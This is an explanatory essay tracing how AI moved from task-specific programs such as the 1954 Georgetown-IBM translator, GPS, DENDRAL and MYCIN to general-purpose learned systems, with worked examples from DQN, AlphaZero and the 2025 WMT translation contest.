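# How general-purpose learned systems overturned the expectation of task-specific AI

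## What "task-specific" and "general-purpose" mean

A task-specific artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a chess program, is programmed or trained to do one task or a few closely related ones. A general-purpose system can do many different kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. The field's founders hoped in the 1950s to build general systems, but their attempts mostly failed. From the 1970s, many researchers came to expect AI to advance one task at a time, with a separate program, and later a separately trained network, for each. That expectation broke down from about 2018, as single models trained on large amounts of text began to translate, summarise, answer questions and write computer code.

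Translation is a convenient example of what changed because people have automated it in three different ways: with hand-written rules, with a network trained only to translate, and with a model trained on all kinds of text and then asked to translate.

### Translation by hand-written rules

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a program that translated Russian sentences into English. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, reconstructs how it worked. The program had a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings and just six rules. One rule swapped words whose order differs in English, such as *gyeneral mayor* ("major general"). In the dictionary, *gyeneral* carried the code 21 and *mayor* the code 110. Whenever the program reached a 110, it looked back for a 21, and if it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order.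 Other codes settled whether the preposition *o* meant "about" or "of". The entry for *nauka* ("science") carried a code that made the program choose "of", giving "science of". Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported that the six rules covered reordering words, choosing between meanings, leaving words out and inserting words.

Somebody had first worked out and written down everything the program could do. Extending it meant writing a new entry for each new word and possibly a new rule for a new construction. According to IBM's press release, the logic for even this small piece of two languages took two and a half times as many instructions as a simulation of a guided missile's flight. Leon Dostert, who led the project for Georgetown, nevertheless forecast that 100 rules would govern 20,000 words, though Hutchins doubts that anyone can now tell how confident Dostert was.

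### A network trained only to translate

A neural network is a program that combines its input with a large set of numbers, called parameters, by fixed arithmetic. The values of these parameters determine what output a given input produces. To make a network translate Russian into English, engineers collect many Russian sentences with English translations, and a training procedure finds parameter values that reproduce the translations well. The engineers don't choose these values by hand or write rules for translating particular words.

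Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For each word of the human translation, the network gives a probability to every word that might come next, based on the Russian sentence and the English words so far. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N words that the human translator actually used, the usual loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

One of the 1954 sentences is "The quality of coal is determined by calory content." A network that gives "coal" a probability of 0.5 after "The quality of" adds 0.69 to the sum in brackets (with its sign reversed), while one that gives it 0.9 adds only 0.11. The training software calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would lower the loss. It adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of sentences. After enough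 rounds, the network gives high probability to good translations, even of sentences not in its training data.

The result is still a task-specific system. If someone types in a question in Russian, the network translates it into English but cannot answer it.

### A model trained on broad text

The third way starts with pretraining, a long first round of training on broad data before anyone has picked a use for the model. Engineers train the model on web pages, books and computer code to predict each word from the words before it. The loss is the same kind of average as before. Some of this text happens to contain translation, as in bilingual websites, language textbooks, and novels that quote a foreign phrase and then explain it. A model can predict such passages better if it can translate, so training that lowers the loss on them also tends to build some ability to translate. Training builds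 many other abilities in the same way and in the same parameters.

To get a translation, a user writes a prompt, which is the text given to the model, such as an instruction to translate into English followed by the Russian sentence. A zero-shot prompt only describes the task, while a few-shot prompt also includes a few worked examples. Neither changes the model's parameters. The company OpenAI made this approach widely known in 2020 with GPT-3. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers of WMT, a yearly translation contest, used one script and a zero-shot instruction to gather entries from about twenty large language models (big models pretrained on text). A different instruction would have made the same models summarise the documents. Prompts can also specify how to do a task, and the call for the next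 contest, *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026), adds written instructions on how to translate the texts. A network trained only on sentence pairs would treat such an instruction as another sentence to translate.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on examples of a chosen task, falls between training from scratch and prompting alone. Most teams at WMT in 2025 used fine-tuning. Algharb, for instance, was a fine-tuned version of Qwen 3, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A foundation model is a pretrained model that serves as the starting point for many uses.

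These systems also differ widely in scale, meaning the size of the model and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Two translation networks that Charles University in Prague trained from scratch for the 2025 contest had fewer than a billion parameters each. Algharb had 14 billion, and DeepSeek-V3, one of the general models that the organisers prompted, has 671 billion.

### How a benchmark compares them

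To compare such different systems, researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. If a model was trained on the test texts, a good score may reflect memorisation, so the WMT organisers looked for recent texts, such as news articles from February 2025. Scoring is harder because a sentence has many acceptable translations. For most languages in 2025, bilingual annotators marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. This is slow and expensive, so the organisers first ranked all the entries with automatic scoring programs and sent only the better ones to the annotators.

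The two rankings differed sharply on one entry. The automatic programs placed Shy-hunyuan-MT, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, first in every language pair but one. From English into Japanese, the human scores put six other systems above it. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this happened because its developers had used programs closely related to the automatic scorers as a training signal. If so, the training improved the automatic score more than the translations.

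### Three expectations in one

The belief that AI would stay task-specific combines at least three expectations, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

The 1954 demonstration needed programming written for its particular task, but neural networks removed that need for translation. An engineer can build a French translator by running the same training code used for other languages on pairs of French and English sentences, and no linguist has to write rules about French word order.

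**Each task needs its own training.** A person can give up the expectation about programming and still hold this one. The French network and the Russian network come from the same code, but they have different parameters, found from different data. Prompted models are evidence against this expectation because they can translate without a separate training run for translation. This doesn't show that they learned to translate without having seen translations. Google, for example, has not published the full training data of its Gemini models, and that data may well include translation exercises.

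One expectation is that **a specialised system will always beat a general one**. This could hold even if the other two expectations failed, since a general system might do a thousand tasks and come second in all of them. A decent argument for it is that a specialist can devote all its parameters and training data to one job. The argument against it is that tasks overlap. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that first-rate machine translation would probably require computers to have some primitive notion of a text's meaning (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016). If Shannon was right, a model that has read about coal mining and geometry has an advantage in translating Russian sentences about coal and angles, because the Russian words for the two share the stem *ugl-*.

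Specialised systems did not always beat general ones in the 2025 WMT results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model working from a prompt, finished in the leading group for 14 of the 16 language pairs scored by people. From English into Serbian it scored 94.2, while NLLB, a translation-only network that Meta released in 2022, scored 53.5. That gap does not cleanly measure the benefit of generality, because NLLB is older and, at 3.3 billion parameters, small by 2025 standards. From English into Chinese, the specialised system Algharb beat Gemini by 88.4 to 83.8. But Algharb began as a general model, so its win supports the view that extra training on one task still helps, rather than the older view that the best translator would be a system that had only ever learned to translate.

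### General methods and general systems

The word "general" is ambiguous because people apply it to both learning methods and trained systems. A general learning method is a training procedure that works on many tasks but produces a separate system for each. For example, the same method can produce a translator from pairs of sentences and a photograph sorter from labelled photographs, but the translator cannot sort photographs. A general-purpose system is a single trained model that can do both tasks.

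A similar distinction applies to computers. The IBM 701 that ran the 1954 demonstration was a general machine running a very narrow program. Even that much generality seemed wasteful to some people at the time. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM told reporters that the company would now design a machine specially for translation, to be ready in three to five years.

By the 2010s neural networks were a highly successful general method, but most systems built with them were still narrow in October 2021, when IEEE Spectrum published *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The article described narrowness as a limit of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) in general, which was already doubtful because GPT-3 was more than a year old. It said that deep-learning systems were built for narrow purposes and could not carry their abilities from one task to another,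 so nobody could sensibly ask a road-clearing army robot for a cup of coffee. It also gave a technical reason, called catastrophic forgetting. When engineers train a network on a new task, the changes to its parameters usually destroy what it could do before, so a network that translates Russian may lose that ability when retrained on German. This happens when a network learns tasks one after another, and pretraining largely avoids it by mixing material for many tasks from the start.

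### What the founders wanted

Some AI researchers aimed for general-purpose machines decades before large language models. In the field's founding document, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems then reserved for humans, and they thought ten people might make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. Herbert Simon, who helped write the General Problem Solver program, said in 1957 that the range of problems machines could handle would grow "in a visible future" to match that of the human mind. Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence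 within his lifetime.

Not everyone was so hopeful. Muehlhauser points out that most early publications made no prediction about the pace of progress, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write. Narrow projects also existed from the beginning. Dostert chose a small practical demonstration in 1954 because he thought it would achieve more than trying to solve the whole problem of translation.

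The expectation of task-specific AI came mostly from the failures that followed. In 1966 an official American committee found that nobody had yet produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect, and the government stopped funding translation projects. Researchers retreated from other general ambitions too. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, later wrote that during the 1970s the field turned from general problem-solving systems to "expert programs", partly because building general systems had proved very hard. Researchers who expected narrow systems therefore had evidence for their view, but it came from attempts to program generality by hand or to get it from very small networks. Nobody had yet tried pretraining at large scale.

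People often describe surprising abilities in the newer systems as "emergent". Some researchers use the word for an ability that large models have and small ones lack, others for one that nobody could predict, and others for one that nobody set out to train. An ability can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. For example, a model might learn to translate without any developer intending it, but improve so smoothly with scale that researchers could have predicted its score.

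## From the General Problem Solver to expert systems, 1957 to 1987

When Herbert Simon made his hopeful prediction in 1957, he was already working on a program meant to solve many kinds of problems. He wrote this program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Thirty years later, most of the excitement in AI was about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow job. The success of two such programs, DENDRAL in chemistry and MYCIN in medicine, did much to cause this shift.

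### How the General Problem Solver worked

Newell, Shaw and Simon described GPS in a conference paper printed in Computers and Automation (1959). The program works on any problem that can be stated in terms of objects and operators. An object is a state of the problem, such as a position on a chessboard. An operator turns one object into another, as a legal move does in chess. Solving a problem means finding a sequence of operators that turns the current object into the desired one.

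GPS chooses its operators by means-ends analysis. It compares the present object with the desired one, picks out a difference between them, and looks for an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator doesn't fit the present object, making it fit becomes a smaller problem, which GPS treats the same way. GPS's creators illustrate the method with a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. The car needs a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

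GPS finds a suitable operator in a table that lists, for each kind of difference, the operators that affect it. It also has a ranking of the differences, so that it deals with the hardest first.

One of the paper's examples is a small puzzle in logic. The letters in it have no meaning, but it is easier to follow if R stands for "the road is open", P for "Paul drives" and Q for "Quinn drives". GPS has to turn

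R and (if not P then Q)

into

(Q or P) and R

using twelve fixed rules for rewriting formulas. A person can see that the two lines say the same thing. GPS gets there by comparing symbols:

1. R is on the left in the first formula and on the right in the second. There is also a difference inside the brackets, but differences in the whole formula outrank differences in a part of it. For differences of position, the table gives a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or". GPS applies it and gets (if not P then Q) and R.
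2. The brackets now contain an "if … then" where the target has an "or". The table's first suggestion for this difference is a rule that needs an "or" to work on. Using it would mean first removing the very difference that GPS is trying to remove, so GPS rejects it.
3. The next suggestion is a rule that turns "if A then B" into "not A or B". Here A is "not P", and two negatives cancel, which gives (P or Q) and R.
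4. P and Q are in the wrong order. GPS uses the swapping rule again, gets (Q or P) and R, finds no remaining difference and stops.

GPS used 16 goals and subgoals for these three rewritings, because it sets up a separate goal each time it tries to transform one formula into another, reduce a difference or apply a rule.

### What people had to prepare for each problem

The same program could prove simple trigonometric identities. Proving that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1 took 33 goals. A later version also worked on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which a small boat has to take both groups across a river without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had got GPS to work on eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi.

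Somebody had to write a description of each kind of task. For logic, this included the grammar of the formulas, the twelve rules, six types of difference, their ranking, and the table connecting differences with rules. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) puts the general core at about 4,700 words of computer memory, the logic description at 2,100 and the river puzzle at 900. The puzzle also needed its own routine for moving the boat, because its moves did not fit conveniently into the form used for the rules of logic. Newell's instructions for adding a new kind of task have about twenty headings.

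GPS only partly removed the need for task-specific programming. Its core could handle several unlike tasks, which was far beyond the translation program of 1954. But a person still had to work out how to express each task as objects, operators and differences, and that can be a large part of solving the problem.

### Why search grew too large

The other problem was the number of possible operator sequences. If b operators apply at every step, there are bᵈ sequences of d steps, so twelve operators give 1,728 sequences of three steps and about 62 billion of ten. Means-ends analysis avoids trying most of them, but it looks only one step ahead, and an operator that removes one difference may introduce another.

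Newell, Shaw and Simon tried to reduce the search with a planning method. GPS would drop some details from a problem, solve the simplified version and use the solution as an outline for the real one. If an outline splits a ten-step problem into two halves of five steps, the number of sequences to consider falls to 2 × 12⁵, or just under 500,000. But an outline can fail once the details return, and the first one did in their own demonstration. They also warned that their printed examples followed the correct path and so left out most of the trial and error.

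The Computers and Automation paper already contains a version of the argument that later counted against GPS. It notes that GPS had very little information about any subject. A trigonometry student, for instance, learns to reduce everything to sines and cosines, while GPS stumbled on roughly that approach in a cumbersome way. The paper suggests that, beyond a certain point, most of the program's general methods would have to be devoted to discovering such special rules. It predicts that GPS would learn them, but the only example of learning it gives is a way of filling in the table of differences.

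### DENDRAL and the chemists' rules

In 1965 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and their colleagues at Stanford University began to build DENDRAL, a program for a single kind of scientific problem. A chemist often knows which atoms a molecule contains but not how they are joined. A mass spectrometer breaks up the molecules and measures the masses of the pieces, and DENDRAL worked back from these masses to the structure. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes the three stages of this process.

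In the planning stage, DENDRAL looks for patterns in the data that point to particular groups of atoms. It can then treat each group as a single atom, which leaves fewer pieces to arrange. A generator then lists every structure that fits the plan and obeys the laws of bonding. Mathematicians had proved that the underlying procedure produces every possible structure exactly once. In the testing stage, DENDRAL predicts what the spectrometer would have recorded for each candidate, compares the prediction with the real data and ranks the candidates by fit.

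Chemists supplied the rules for planning and testing. A typical rule specifies which bonds in a given arrangement of atoms will break, and with what probability. The chemist Carl Djerassi and his laboratory worked with the programmers on these rules for years.

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) shows how much such knowledge helped with one problem, a molecule with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N. Each row of the table adds a source of knowledge to those above it.

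| Knowledge added | Structures left to consider |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb about mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

The drop from a million structures to one in the last row is the most impressive, but it comes from new data about the molecule as well as new rules. Nuclear magnetic resonance is a different measurement, which gives information about the surroundings of the hydrogen atoms. The previous two rows are a cleaner test of the chemists' knowledge because they use the mass spectrum alone. There, that knowledge cut the number of candidates by a factor of about 14.

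DENDRAL was useful to working chemists, and by 1977 its results had appeared in 25 papers in chemistry journals. Its generator could handle any molecule, but with real instrument data the program rivalled human experts only on the few families of molecules for which chemists had given it detailed rules. On those families, it was usually faster and more accurate than the experts.

*On Generality and Problem Solving* (Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, 1971) argued that general problem solvers were "too weak to be used as the basis for building high-performance systems". It distinguished generality, the range of problems a program can work on, from expertness, the quality of its answers and the resources needed to produce them. Its evidence included people as well as programs. A chess master is unlikely to be an expert at algebra too, and human problem solvers are weak outside their specialities.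 In a note on his copy of the chapter, Feigenbaum traced it to a 1968 talk and called it the first publication of the generalisation that "knowledge is power".

The comparison with people suggests that skill in chess doesn't turn into skill in algebra, but it doesn't show that a single system couldn't have both. A chess master may lack algebra only because there wasn't time to learn it. *On Generality and Problem Solving* itself allows for something like such a system. It ends with a design based on the "big switch" theory of generality, on which a general problem solver is roughly a collection of specialists and a means of choosing between them.

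### MYCIN

MYCIN grew out of Edward Shortliffe's doctoral work at Stanford. It helped doctors identify the bacteria causing blood infections and meningitis and choose drugs against them. Its knowledge consisted of rules from specialists, each with a number for how certain the rule was. One rule applied when a blood culture contained rod-shaped bacteria that stained "gram-negative" in a standard laboratory test and the patient had weakened defences. It assigned a certainty of 0.6 that the organism was *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

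MYCIN reasoned backwards from a question, such as which organism was present, to the rules whose conclusions would help answer it. It checked the conditions of those rules by using further rules or requesting information from the doctor. When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties a and b, MYCIN combined them as a + b(1 − a), so certainties of 0.6 and 0.4 gave 0.76. A doctor could ask why the program needed a piece of information, and it would display the rule it was trying to use.

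In an early test that Feigenbaum reports, a majority of the expert judges found MYCIN's decisions the same as their own, or as good, in 90% of cases. The judges knew that they were rating a program. Victor Yu and colleagues removed this source of bias in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, published in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1979. For each of ten difficult meningitis cases, they collected ten treatments: MYCIN's, those of five specialists on the Stanford faculty, those of three less senior people, including a medical student, and the one the patient had actually received. Eight outside experts then rated every treatment without knowing where it came from.

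The experts found MYCIN's choice acceptable in 65% of their ratings. The five specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. Each prescriber received 80 ratings, so MYCIN led the best specialist by only two. The study is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists for meningitis, but not that it prescribed better. The low scores overall also show how much the experts disagreed about which treatments were acceptable.

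MYCIN could not handle questions outside its subject, even closely related medical ones. John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth project, gave an example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of fluid loss long before then. MYCIN had rules about bacteria and drugs but none about the effects of severe untreated diarrhoea.

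MYCIN's reasoning procedure was much easier to reuse in other fields than its knowledge. Engineers at Stanford replaced its rules about infections with 55 rules about the lungs to make a new program called PUFF. This took less than 50 hours of a specialist's time and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the specialist about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match the engineers required. The engineers therefore had a general method for building expert systems, but each system they built with it was still specific to one task.

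According to Lenat and Feigenbaum, there were thousands of expert systems by 1987, in fields from geology to finance. Newell, the co-author of GPS, wrote in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983) that AI advanced largely by taking on one task after another. He suggested that one could write the field's history as a map of the tasks its programs had managed.

### The Knowledge Principle

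Lenat and Feigenbaum drew what they called the Knowledge Principle from the experience of these years. According to this principle, a system performs at a high level "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". This knowledge includes methods and rules of thumb as well as facts. The word "specific" matters because they thought only a small part of this knowledge would still be powerful if generalised across subjects.

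PUFF is some of the best evidence for the principle. It shared a reasoning procedure with MYCIN, and their different rules made MYCIN competent on infections and PUFF on lungs. DENDRAL's table also supports the principle. But people built expert systems for tasks that suited rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum observed that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence in many useful jobs. A survey of such jobs will find that rules work well, but this is little evidence about jobs like recognising a face, for which nobody could write down adequate rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum listed perception and movement among the areas where the principle might not apply.

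They also made an exception for tasks with a fixed standard to reach, such as beating every human at chess, where a large enough increase in computing speed might substitute for knowledge. IBM's Deep Blue supported this exception in 1997, when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to 200 million positions a second, though its designers had also built in a good deal of chess knowledge. The principle seems right for many tasks, as long as "primarily" is not read as "always".

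Lenat and Feigenbaum went further and argued that people must enter the knowledge by hand, because they believed that a program learns slowly when it knows little. Lenat had seen this in his own work. His program AM began with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb, and it produced hundreds of surprising results before it stalled. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen subjects and also stalled. Lenat blamed the small amount of knowledge that both had started with. He and Feigenbaum expected that once people had supplied a large amount, programs could learn by reading and finally by making discoveries.

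This is a weaker argument than the one for the Knowledge Principle. It rests on two programs that stalled, but both learned by inventing and testing concepts, and other ways of learning might need less knowledge to start with. META-DENDRAL, a program from Feigenbaum's own group, was a counterexample. It took the spectra of molecules with known structures and searched for rules about how they break apart. Feigenbaum reports that its rules rivalled those of the experts, and that for one family of ringed molecules it found good rules that chemists had not yet worked out. His group had built it because getting knowledge out of experts had become the bottleneck. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), a later history of the project, describes automatic learning of such knowledge as the project's route to generality.

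In 1987, a defender of hand-coding could reasonably have replied that META-DENDRAL proved the point, because its designers had already given it a great deal of chemistry, including a language for describing molecules and limits on what a rule could look like. Learning was also difficult because much of what experts know isn't in books. Feigenbaum notes that no medical textbook of the time contained PUFF's rules.

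Lenat and Feigenbaum called the evidence for the Knowledge Principle overwhelming, but the basis for their programme of hand-coding, reading and discovery only moderate. They claimed that hand-coding was the fastest method only "in the 80's". They were more dismissive of neural networks, the approach that eventually replaced it, and included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of wishes they thought would not come true. Large networks have since learned a vast amount of specific knowledge from text, without anyone entering it as rules. This is evidence against the need for hand-coding, but it is consistent with the claim that competence takes a lot of knowledge.

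### Cyc and the problem of generality

Expert systems were brittle, in that they failed abruptly on problems outside their subject. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin-disease program that diagnoses a rusty car with measles. People handle unfamiliar situations better because they can fall back on general knowledge, such as the fact that only living things get diseases, or on analogies with other things they know. To give computers this kind of knowledge, Lenat had started the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. It aimed to encode by hand most of the common sense that people take for granted.

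His team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, looking less for the facts it stated than for what its writers assumed every reader knew. If an article said that a furnace uses up coke to turn ore into metal, the team could enter that coke and ore must each be worth less than the metal. They would then look for a more general rule, such as that the products of a commercial process are worth more than its inputs.

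Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that fewer than a million frames, each a structured record of one concept, would be enough for a significant gain. They gave three estimates of the total, all near this figure. Cyc's own was 30,000 encyclopedia articles at 30 frames each, or 900,000 frames. Marvin Minsky's was four new long-term memories an hour for the 200,000 hours from birth to adulthood, or 800,000 memories. A Japanese dictionary project started from 200,000 words, with a frame for each in a few languages. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because each estimate depends on a guess about how much knowledge corresponds to one article, hour or word.

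They expected the work to take about two hundred person-years, $50 million and a decade. Each person would have to add about 5,000 frames a year, or some twenty every working day, while keeping them usable alongside everyone else's. They expected the system to then reach human breadth and depth of knowledge through a second decade of learning, mainly by reading. Lenat was still working on Cyc when he died in 2023, and it had never made the planned move from hand-coding to learning mainly by reading.

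Cyc is an important exception to the expectation that AI would remain task-specific. Lenat wanted one system that could support many tasks, and he thought this was possible within his career. He differed from the later builders of general systems mainly in how he expected the system to acquire its knowledge.

McCarthy was less optimistic about how close such a system was. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, his 1987 revision of his 1971 Turing Award lecture, he wrote that AI's lack of generality had been obvious in 1958 and 1971 and still was. The most visible symptom was that adding a small ability to a program often meant rewriting it, starting with its data structures. He credited GPS with separating the pursuit of goals from the details of a subject. He thought it had failed as a general problem solver because many problems do not consist of transforming one expression into another,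 and most common sense does not fit into rules for such transformations.

McCarthy and Lenat agreed that machines needed a large body of common sense, but they disagreed about the obstacle. Lenat and Feigenbaum held that existing reasoning methods were good enough and that machines lacked knowledge. McCarthy thought nobody yet knew how to write common sense down in a form that any program could use. He looked for the answer in mathematical logic, including ways to withdraw a conclusion when new facts arrive and to state the context in which a fact holds.

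## One learning method, a separate network for each task, 2008 to 2019

Lenat and McCarthy both expected people to write down the knowledge that a general machine would start from. In the decades after 1987, researchers increasingly had programs learn from data instead. By the 2010s one training procedure could produce strong programs for many different tasks, but engineers still trained a separate network for each. The best-known game-playing systems and most programs that analysed language were built this way.

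### Learning Atari games from the screen

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a score. In the early 1990s, the backgammon program TD-Gammon reached a superhuman level this way by playing against itself. The same approach then did less well at chess, Go and checkers. As Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues recount in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), many researchers concluded that the approach only worked in backgammon, perhaps because the dice lead a program into a wide variety of positions.

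Mnih's group worked at DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. They built a program called DQN (deep Q-network) and tested it on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The network's input is the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. For each joystick action, it outputs an estimate of the points still to come after that action. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random so that it keeps trying new things.

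Nobody tells the program which action was right, so the training target has to come from the game itself. Let Q(s, a) be the network's estimate for taking action a when the recent screens are s. If the action earns r points and leads to screens s′, the target for Q(s, a) is

r + 0.99 × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any next action a′).

The loss is the square of the gap between the target and the estimate. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the network's estimate for moving left is 4, the move earns 1 point, and the highest estimate on the next screen is 5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so training raises the estimate for moving left. The factor 0.99 makes later points count slightly less than immediate ones. At first almost all the estimates are wrong, but the points come from the game itself, so estimates for the moments just before a point tend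 to improve first, followed by estimates for the moves that lead up to them.

Networks trained like this had often been unstable, partly because successive screens are nearly identical and the program's own actions determine what data it trains on. If it mostly moves left, for example, most of its new data comes from the left side of the screen. DQN therefore keeps its last million frames in memory and trains on random samples from them. A later version also calculates the targets with an older copy of the network, replaced only at intervals, so that the targets don't shift with every adjustment.

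In 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues reported results on 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published in Nature. They used the same architecture and settings for every game. They had chosen the settings through informal trials on five of the games and kept them unchanged for the other 44, which is good evidence that the method did not need tuning for each game. An earlier version of the method, from 2013, had needed one exception. It normally chose an action on every fourth frame, but the lasers in Space Invaders blinked at a rate that left them out of the frames it used, so the programmers switched to every third frame for that game.

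However, the group trained a separate network from scratch on each game. Each network had about 1.7 million parameters, calculated from its layer sizes, and the Pong and Breakout networks shared none of their trained values.

For comparison, a professional games tester played each game after about two hours of practice. Mnih and colleagues put the results on a scale where random play scores 0% and the tester scores 100%:

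100 × (DQN's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score).

This figure varied widely between games in the 2013 results, which used a different expert player. In Breakout, DQN averaged 168 points, the expert 31 and random play 1.2, which gives 560%. In Seaquest, a submarine game, DQN averaged 1,705, the expert 28,010 and random play 110, which gives about 6%.

In 2015 DQN did better than the best earlier learning programs on 43 of the 49 games, and it passed 75% of the human tester's score on 29. The "human-level" in the paper's title refers to this 75% threshold. DQN had about 38 days of playing time on each game, more than 400 times as long as the tester practiced. In Breakout it learned an impressive strategy, digging a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and destroyed many of them.

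The program did badly at games that require long plans, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to get past several obstacles before scoring any points. Random actions almost never get that far, so the program has nothing to learn from. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, got substantially better results on this game and on Private Eye by starting training from positions that human players had reached. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a 2020 system succeeded on 57 Atari games with an extra controller that managed its learning.

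### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero applied one learning method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The best chess programs were already far better than any human, but they were highly specialised. Stockfish, which won a leading computer championship in 2016, judged positions by features that people had designed, such as pawn structure and king safety. It searched about 70 million positions a second, using many rules of thumb to choose which moves to examine. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero replaced the hand-designed features and specialised search with a neural network and a general search procedure.

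The network gives a probability p to each move in a position and estimates the position's value v, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before each move in training, the program explores 800 continuations, concentrating on moves with a high probability or value and on moves it has not yet explored much. Each move receives a share π of this exploration. These shares are usually a better guide than the network's initial probabilities because they reflect what could happen later in the game.

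The program picks moves for both sides from these shares and plays on to a result z, which is 1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p,

where the sum covers all the moves, plus a small penalty on large parameters. The squared term shrinks as the predicted value approaches the actual result. The rest works like the translator's loss, except that the network learns to predict the search's preferences instead of a human's next word. A better network then makes the next search better, which gives the network something better to learn from.

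AlphaZero started from random play in each game and then played a match of 100 games against a strong program.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training |
| Won, drawn, lost | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Practice games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Grids describing a position | 119 | 362 | 17 |
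| Moves the network can output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |

The training times are short only because the group used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate practice games. A single chip would have needed about five years for the chess games. The match with Stockfish was also on unequal hardware, since AlphaZero ran on four of these chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors. In Go, AlphaZero played a version of DeepMind's earlier program that had trained for three days, although DeepMind had trained another version for much longer. The Go result therefore shows that the more general method was at least competitive with the specialised one, but not that it produced the strongest Go player.

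Silver and colleagues kept nearly all the settings the same for the three games. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change a position's value. Chess has no such symmetry, because pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero didn't use it, even in Go. People still supplied each game's exact rules and a way of encoding its positions and moves. They also adjusted the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves.

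DeepMind trained "a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game". As the last two rows of the table show, the networks took inputs of different shapes. The chess network takes 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares and the Go network takes 17 grids of 19 by 19 points, so the chess network could not take a Go position as input without being rebuilt.

### Why people could call these systems both general and narrow

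The Nature paper describes DQN as an attempt at a single algorithm that could develop many different skills, "a central goal of general artificial intelligence". There is a good case that it was progress towards that goal, because researchers had suspected that TD-Gammon's success depended on peculiarities of backgammon, and a similar approach later worked on boxing, car racing and shooting games. AlphaZero's results were stronger evidence, because its opponents in chess and shogi contained years of specialised human work.

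But IEEE Spectrum's 2021 complaint about narrowness applies to all of these trained networks. Learning shogi did not help AlphaZero learn chess, although the games are related, because the chess network started from random parameters. Both projects used a general learning method but did not produce a general-purpose system.

The 49 networks, together with a switch for choosing between them, could be considered a general Atari player. This is roughly the "big switch" theory of generality that Feigenbaum's group had discussed in 1971. It works well enough for a fixed list of games, but a fiftieth game would require running the whole training procedure again, and the existing networks would not make it any shorter. Having to retrain matters little to someone with a few important tasks and plenty of time to prepare, but a lot to someone who wants a machine to handle tasks that nobody anticipated.

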